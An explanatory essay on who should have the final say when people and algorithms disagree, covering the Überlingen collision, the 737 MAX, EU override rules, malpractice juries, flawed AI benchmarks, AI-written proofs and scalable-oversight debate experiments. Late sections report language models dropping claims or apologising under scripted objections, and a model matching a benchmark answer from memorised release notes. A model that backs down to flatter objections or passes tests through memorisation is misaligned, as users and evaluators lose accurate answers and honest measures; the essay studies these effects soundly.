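The pilots of two airliners on a collision course have about half a minute to act, whereas a screening panel can take its time deciding whether to recall a woman. Each crew also has to act without knowing what the other will do. In such cases it can be better to decide in advance whose answer prevails than to work out each time who is right. Such a rule can be good even if the side it favours is sometimes wrong, because people who know the rule can act at once and predict what others will do.

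### Two airliners over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, explains why the controller responsible for them in Zurich noticed the danger so late. His colleague had gone to rest. Maintenance work had disabled the conflict warnings on his radar screen and the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres. He was also moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried 11 times to phone him.

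Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. It picks up signals from nearby aircraft, projects their paths and recalculates every second the time left until the aircraft are closest. At that height it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it can issue a "resolution advisory", a spoken instruction to climb or descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
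|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't take it in |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

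The Tupolev was just starting to descend when TCAS alerted its crew to climb. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed this out, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended the discussion, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

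Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not also descended in response to TCAS. The accident happened because the crews followed different sources, so asking whether TCAS or the controller was right does not explain it.

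### Why one crew's advice depends on the other's

When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who hears "climb" should therefore expect the other aircraft to descend. TCAS advised the Boeing to descend because it was reporting a height 25 to 50 feet below the Tupolev's, and the opposite advice would have required their paths to cross. The controller's instruction made sense only if the Boeing stayed level, and he didn't know that TCAS had advised it to descend.

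A simple model shows why a firm rule helps. Suppose a controller tells one crew to descend, TCAS tells that crew to climb and the other to descend, and each crew independently follows TCAS with probability *p*. Both descend if the first crew follows the controller and the second follows TCAS, which has a probability of *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 25% if *p* is 50%, and still 9% if *p* is 90%. The probability is zero if crews always follow TCAS or always ignore it.

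A rule favouring the controller would not have worked as well. The controller had told only the Tupolev to descend. Under a rule of "follow the controller if he has given an instruction, and otherwise follow TCAS", the Tupolev would have obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have obeyed TCAS, and they would have collided as they did. To make the controller's word final, crews would have had to ignore TCAS altogether, which would have left them without protection whenever a controller failed to notice a conflict.

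TCAS also had better information about the immediate danger. The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and he learned about TCAS advice only if a crew reported it by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. The BFU accepts that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but says they have no better basis for deciding than TCAS does.

### How the rule changed

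Before the accident, pilots could find support for either choice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, said nothing in its TCAS procedures should stop pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". In a mostly technical annex, it also warned them against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited such manoeuvres too, but it described looking out and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. The Tupolev's pilots had trained on TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator.

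In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller said before, during or after them. Under ICAO's amended procedure, which took effect in 2003, pilots must respond immediately, follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. European operating rules, quoted in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, set the same priority.

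Pilots may refuse a TCAS advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over it. ICAO cautions pilots against trusting their eyes over TCAS, especially at night, because the aircraft they see may not be the one that caused the advisory. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to look for traffic to their right, but the Boeing was to their left.

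Even a clear rule needs a plan for people who break it. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its advice, but not while they were within 100 feet of each other in height, and these two were descending at nearly the same height. Eurocontrol found that a modification engineers had developed before the accident would have reversed the advice in time to keep the aircraft apart, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed.

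### When software had the last word by default

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are a warning against a rule that pilots should always give way to software. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it was not too high.

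The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control column, but it started again about five seconds after they released the switches. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had to work out what was happening while several alarms were sounding.

They could have stopped it by cutting the power to the motor that MCAS was using. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but they were flying so fast that they could not move the controls far enough by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

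MCAS prevailed over the pilots because it acted quickly and repeatedly before they could diagnose the fault, although no rule gave it the last word. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the reading becomes too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

### When it is safe to let the algorithm prevail

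Debevoise & Plimpton suggest giving a machine authority over a person when a decision is urgent, the person may be impaired, and a human mistake would do much more harm than a machine's. One of their examples is a delivery truck that pulls over when it detects that its driver has fallen asleep, where a false alarm would only delay the delivery.

The comparison of harms can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the algorithm is wrong when it and the person disagree, *M* the harm from wrongly following the algorithm, and *H* the harm from wrongly following the person. If one of them must be right, the algorithm should prevail when

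*q* × *M* < (1 − *q*) × *H*

A needless TCAS climb is gentle and normally takes an aircraft a few hundred feet off its assigned height for a short time. Suppose ignoring a necessary advisory does 1,000 times as much harm as following a needless one. Pilots should then follow advisories that conflict with a controller's instructions, even if 99% of those advisories are needless.

A needless push from MCAS could destroy the aircraft. False readings were rare across all flights, but once the sensor had failed, nearly every activation on that flight was wrong. An algorithm with the last word therefore needs a way to detect bad inputs and stop acting on them. If it can't, people need an override they can find and use in time.

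TCAS can have such failures too. Each aircraft carries only one unit, with no backup, and an airline may keep flying the aircraft for up to ten days after the unit breaks. But the pilots still have a controller and their own eyes if it fails. Even a working unit only advises them. They still fly the aircraft and can refuse advice that would take them into a mountain.

People also have to know the rule and practise following it, or it will not produce the predictable behaviour that justifies having it. The Tupolev's crew had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator, and most 737 MAX pilots had not heard of MCAS before the first crash.

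### Letting either side raise the alarm

A rule can also give the last word to whichever side raises an alarm. In Debevoise & Plimpton's example, a suspicious mole is biopsied if either the dermatologist or the software classifies it as cancerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and each side correctly identifies 90% of the cancers and 90% of the harmless moles. On her own, the dermatologist misses 10 cancers and orders 90 needless biopsies. If their errors are independent, the rule reduces the missed cancers to one but raises the needless biopsies to 171.

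Total errors rise from 100 to 172. The rule is still an improvement if missing a cancer is more than nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, which is plausible for moles. The rule would be harder to defend for breast screening.

When a decision is easy to reverse, the firm suggests letting the machine act first and having a person undo the decision if necessary. A bank's software can block a suspicious card payment in a fraction of a second, and an employee can unblock the card after talking to the customer. This works because a short delay usually does the customer little harm.

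### Balls, strikes and appeals

Major League Baseball introduced a rule in 2026 that gives a machine the last word only when a player asks for it. The umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can then challenge the call, and the automated system's reading is final. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds, according to ESPN's *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker* (2026).

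Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) counted 4,452 challenges by about mid-June, of which 53.3% overturned the umpire's call.

| Who challenged | Challenges | Calls overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Catcher | 2,296 | 59.4% |
| Batter | 2,064 | 47.4% |
| Pitcher | 92 | 34.8% |

The overall overturn rate had barely changed since opening weekend, when 54% of 175 challenges succeeded, according to TSN's *MLB reveals 54 per cent overturn rate after opening weekend* (2026).

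Players challenge only the few calls they doubt, so these figures don't mean that umpires get half of their calls wrong. The limit on failed challenges encourages players to be selective. Some wrong calls still stand because nobody noticed them or the team had run out of challenges. Catchers may do better than batters because they have a better view of the pitch, but they may also choose easier calls to challenge.

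Part of the disagreement comes from how the league defined a strike for the machine. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026) describes a zone 17 inches wide that extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or about 19 to 39 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter. The system checks where the ball is as it passes the middle of home plate. The traditional strike zone covers the whole depth of the plate, so a sharply dropping pitch could pass through it at the front and be too low by the middle. The machine would call that pitch a ball, even though an umpire would be right to call it a strike under the traditional definition.

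The measurement has some error too. The system uses Hawk-Eye cameras, whose makers once put their average error in tennis at 3.6 millimetres. The error in baseball may be larger or smaller. If it were the same size and followed a bell curve, a pitch measured 2 millimetres outside the zone would have about a one-in-three chance of having touched it, and one measured 10 millimetres outside would have about a 1% chance. An error of one centimetre in the batter's recorded height would also move the top of the zone by about half a centimetre.

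The league can tolerate such errors because the same system judges both teams, and a small random error favours neither of them. Players also benefit from a final ruling because it ends the argument. A patient gets no comparable benefit when a wrong diagnosis is final, so baseball's success with the rule is little evidence that hospitals should adopt a similar one.

### The right to override in European law

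European law generally favours letting a person overrule the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and they should remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

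High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing, along with AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Civil aviation has its own safety rules, so Article 14 doesn't conflict with the priority pilots give to TCAS.

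Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify when people should override an algorithm, so a hospital could comply and still tell its doctors to follow the algorithm unless they can name a fact it lacks. A policy that never allowed an override would be much harder to justify, although the Act requires the ability to override only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Acting on a match therefore requires the software and two people to agree, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check when the software finds no match. This protects people from false accusations but means some real matches are missed, which is the opposite of the rule for moles.

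### What happens in front of a jury

A doctor who is free to override an algorithm may still have to defend the decision in court. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might react. The participants, who numbered 1,334 according to 2 Minute Medicine, read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing either a brain bleed that led to irreversible brain damage or a lung cancer that led to the patient's death.

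Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. The control condition did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used AI, which had either flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed or missed it too. Some of these participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

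*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality when an AI had flagged it than when the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist had made the same mistake on the same scan. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were lower when the AI had missed it.

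The AI's agreement may not help a doctor nearly as much. According to notes for the podcast Code & Cure, radiologists who missed an abnormality got little protection from blame when the AI had missed it too. If that is right, using AI makes a doctor easier to blame when it catches something she missed but gives her little excuse when it misses the same thing.

Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI flagged the abnormality, because a radiologist who gets such a warning should look again. But the strength of the warning depends on how often the AI's flags are wrong. Fewer participants sided against the radiologist when the researchers told them the AI's false discovery rate (the share of its flags that are wrong) or its false omission rate (the share of its "normal" readings that are wrong).

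This information matters because a court sees only the cases that ended badly. The London panels dismissed the software's flags for 2,400 women, and only the 93 with cancer would have had a reason to sue. A juror who hears about one of those 93, and nothing about the 2,307 without cancer, will probably overestimate how strong a warning the flag was.

### Deferring to avoid a lawsuit

The fear of a lawsuit can change a doctor's decision without changing her opinion. Suppose she thinks missing a cancer is nine times as bad for the patient as a needless follow-up test. By the earlier formula, she should order the test when the chance of cancer is above 10%. Now suppose an AI has flagged the scan, and the prospect of being sued for ignoring a correct flag raises the ratio she acts on from 9 to 39. Her threshold falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If she thinks the chance of cancer is 5%, she will order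 the test, even though she believes the AI is probably wrong and the test isn't worthwhile for the patient.

Bernstein calls this a concern about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans that raise costs and worry patients. If it is common, a hospital can't assume that doctors who follow the AI always agree with it. The same problem arose with the bail judges who followed recommendations to detain people just before an election. A hospital that wants to know who is right more often should record both the doctor's estimate before she sees the AI's output and her final decision.

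The way a doctor uses AI also affects how much blame she gets. In a later experiment, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the team randomly divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. One group heard about a radiologist who read a scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The other heard about a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In both cases, the radiologist missed the same brain bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

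Reading the scan first lets the radiologist form an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced. But the experiment measured blame, not accuracy, so it can't show that the second reading catches more bleeds. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and that each practice must decide whether the legal protection is worth the time.

These experiments show how members of the public react to short descriptions of a case. In a real trial, both sides would call expert witnesses, and the jurors would have to reach a verdict together. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents for how AI changes liability in radiology.

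The American Medical Association wants laws that shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data. A shield could make doctors less afraid to override an algorithm, but a broad one could also make them less careful about following it. Disclosing error rates has less of a drawback. Doctors need them to decide how much weight to give an algorithm's warning, and jurors need them to judge that decision fairly.

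## How can a disagreement be settled when the expert cannot easily check the answer?

Measuring how often an algorithm is wrong requires finding out which of its answers were right. For most of the algorithms discussed so far, a biopsy, a repaid loan or a patient's later health could settle at least some cases. There is no comparable test for a proof of a new theorem. The only ground truth available may be expert opinion, and if the algorithm is as good as the experts, there may be no more competent judge.

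One option is to test algorithms on questions that experts have already answered, and to count any answer that differs from the expert's as a mistake. This makes sense only as long as the experts make far fewer mistakes than the algorithm.

### Mistakes in the answer key

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people review the problems and released a new version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose, while their ranking stayed much the same. Some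 of the models' correct answers had probably been marked wrong in the old version.

Such mistakes become more important as models improve. Suppose experts write 1,000 problems and get the answers to 50 of them wrong. Suppose also that models do as well on those 50 as on the rest, and never make the same mistake as the experts. A model that solves 30% of the problems will disagree with the answer key on about 715 and be right on only 15 of those, so it makes sense to believe the key. A model that solves 95% will disagree on about 98 and be right on about 48, so the same key is wrong in about half of the disagreements.

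SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model has to fix a problem in real software, and tests it can't see determine whether it succeeded. Three software engineers checked each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of the tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

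In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a model could solve the problem and still fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

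The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions cause repeated failures, so the audit was bound to find many of them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Auditing only failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. The 59.4% is a better guide to how often the test is to blame when a strong model keeps failing it. For about 40% of the audited tasks, the engineers found no serious flaw, and the model was probably wrong.

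OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the set's 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and a separate team of engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The estimate leaves out any flaws the filter missed, since only the flagged tasks were examined more closely. But the filter examined successes as well as failures, and the engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks were flawed mainly because their tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

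OpenAI benefits if its models' failures turn out to be caused by flawed tests, though anyone can check the published examples. Its first audit also found that a model's agreement with an answer key can be a sign that the model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Prior exposure is the likely explanation when a model matches a key containing something that nobody could have worked out.

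### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A person can therefore check the work of an algorithm that is much better at factoring than they are.

Ordinary mathematical proofs are harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts quickly began to question several submitted solutions that had at first looked credible.

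A formal proof avoids much of this difficulty. Its writer spells out every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Mathematicians need to trust the checking program, but they don't need to trust the proof's author or be able to find the proof themselves. OpenAI announced solutions to ten longstanding problems in August 2026, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026).

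But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and nobody knows whether an odd number can be perfect. Suppose someone formalises this question but leaves out the words "other than itself". Any number above 1 is smaller than the sum of *all* its divisors, because that sum includes both the number and 1. Lean will then accept an easy proof that no odd number above 1 is "perfect", but the original question remains open.

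Epoch AI faces this risk in a newer benchmark of 68 unsolved problems. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of them in Lean, and Epoch AI had AI write the other 18. Epoch AI says these statements are fairly simple and passed its own review but may contain errors, and it is looking for more experts to check them. Checking a statement is still much less work than checking a proof, because a statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands.

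### A correct theorem with the wrong paper

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The company published a paper arguing that they don't, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

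A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean version is not a faithful translation of the paper. Lemma 8.6 in the paper is stronger than the result proved in the Lean code. Passing Lean's check therefore can't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

Even so, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. An expert who found a gap in Lemma 8.6 could be right about the paper but wrong to conclude that the theorem is false. Mathematicians need to say which of the two they are disputing before they argue.

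*Unit* (2026) suggests writing formal proofs so that their named steps correspond to those of a detailed written proof. It presents this as a way to help a human reader compare the two, not as a way for a computer to certify that they match.

### What has happened to the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them without a complete formal proof. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

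OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one contained a wrong sign that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the mistake in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

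Three withdrawals out of 722 don't imply an error rate of 0.4%, because experts had hardly begun to check the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicts that most of the manuscripts will prove correct or fixable, but that some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. By late November, more than half of the proofs still had no Lean verification. The withdrawals and corrections are the clearest verdicts so far on results that have not been formalised.

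Some experts can't tell whether a manuscript is correct. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. That doesn't mean it contains a mistake. But if a manuscript is unreadable and has no formal proof, the main reason to believe it is the model's record, which outsiders can't yet estimate well. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Any convincing but wrong proofs among those attempts would help mathematicians judge how far to trust a convincing manuscript.

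Experts have even less evidence for judging a claim that OpenAI made in late October. The company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is public, other experts can't confirm the claim or find a mistake in it.

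### Running a program to check the answer

A program can calculate the answer to many questions that have no formal proof. If a model's answer is that exactly 83 whole numbers meet some condition, a short program can test every candidate and count the ones that meet it.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested this on 150 mathematics competition questions. Three freely available models each answered every question 16 times, and the most common answer became that model's vote. The model then wrote eight programs to solve the question. If enough programs returned the same answer and it differed from the vote, that answer replaced the vote.

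| Programs that had to agree | Wrong votes corrected, per 100 cases | Right votes spoiled, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 |

When seven or all eight programs had to agree, they corrected fewer votes, but still more than they made wrong. Asking the same model to reason through the question eight more times changed very few votes, and none at these two stricter settings.

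The gain is small because the programs rarely changed the result of the vote. When all eight programs had to agree, they did so on only eight different questions, so it could be luck that no votes were spoiled. A program can also run without errors but solve the wrong problem, for example by counting from 0 when the question says to start from 1. As with a formal statement, someone has to check that the program matches the question. Ma and Zhang also didn't separate the effect of running the programs from the effect of writing them.

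They found little benefit in letting one model correct another. A more accurate model could improve a weaker model's votes, but no combination clearly beat the more accurate model alone.

### Two models argue before a weaker judge

If no program can check the answer, two models could argue about it in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Suppose one model's answer is that a company's accounts are correct, and the other's is that they aren't. A judge who couldn't audit 10,000 entries can still check the one entry that the second model identifies as false. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the honest model an advantage.

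*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments on debate. In 2022, researchers tested debate on questions about a text and found that it often failed to make judges more accurate. Later studies had better results after training or selecting more persuasive debaters. Most of the successes came from experiments in which the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. A debater can supply the missing information by quoting the text, but a quotation doesn't help a judge who lacks the skill to understand it. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate sometimes did worse than letting a model answer directly.

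Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a cooperative method. They gave pairs of models difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five rounds. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

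| How the final answer was chosen | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

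Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average. But because exactly one model was right each time, choosing between their answers at random would have been right 50% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were after a debate. Always following the better model would also have beaten cooperation on average, but finding out which model is better requires some questions with known answers.

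The cooperative method also left the judge with little to do, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Nearly all the wrong final answers arose because the model that had been right gave up its answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only about 38% of the time, although Claude alone had been right 64% of the time.

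The models' stated confidence did little to reveal these traps. The researchers scored it by squared error, counting "high" confidence as 75%. A model whose stated confidence was always high would score 0.06 when it was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. The actual scores were about 0.1 and 0.5, so the models must have been nearly as confident when wrong as when right.

The study used no human judges and assumed both models were honest. Debate did slightly better than cooperation when the judge was stronger, so a human expert might do better with debate than these judges did. Anyone who uses the cooperative method should keep the models' original answers, because once the models agree, those answers may be the only sign that the question was in doubt.

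### When the model backs down

An expert can also argue with a language model. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 models respond to objections. Each model answered questions on subjects such as health, law and history, then received a scripted objection such as "That's completely false." The objections did not depend on the model's answers, so they contained no evidence that it was wrong.

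Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim in 65.0%, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Another model classified the replies, and its choices matched a human's in 71% of a sample. About a third of the replies included an apology, but an apology is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer, because 59% of the replies with one left the claim unchanged.

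When a model drops a claim, that is also weak evidence that the claim was false. On factual questions, about 96% of the models' first answers were right, so right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about 24 to 1. Most dropped factual claims would therefore be false only if the models dropped false claims more than 24 times as often as true ones. If a model drops false claims three times as often as true ones, a claim it drops is still 89% likely to be true.

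Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell. They also cite research that traces part of this habit to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that is accurate.

The share of claims that models dropped when challenged ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. The fact that a model keeps a claim isn't good evidence that the claim is right, because a model that drops only 0.8% of its claims will keep most of its false ones too, unless it makes hardly any mistakes. For health advice, 57% of the replies deferred to someone else, often by recommending a doctor, which doesn't help if the person objecting is a doctor.

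An expert who is arguing with a model can learn more by starting a new conversation and presenting both answers without saying which is hers. She can also tell the model in one conversation that the first answer is wrong, and in another that the second is wrong. If it agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence for either answer. Even better, she can ask for the exact step at which one of the answers fails.

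24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's claimed mathematical results, and the reply called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That verdict is weak evidence on its own, because it is the opinion of a model that may be wrong. If the model had pointed to a wrong sign in a particular equation, any mathematician could have checked that equation.
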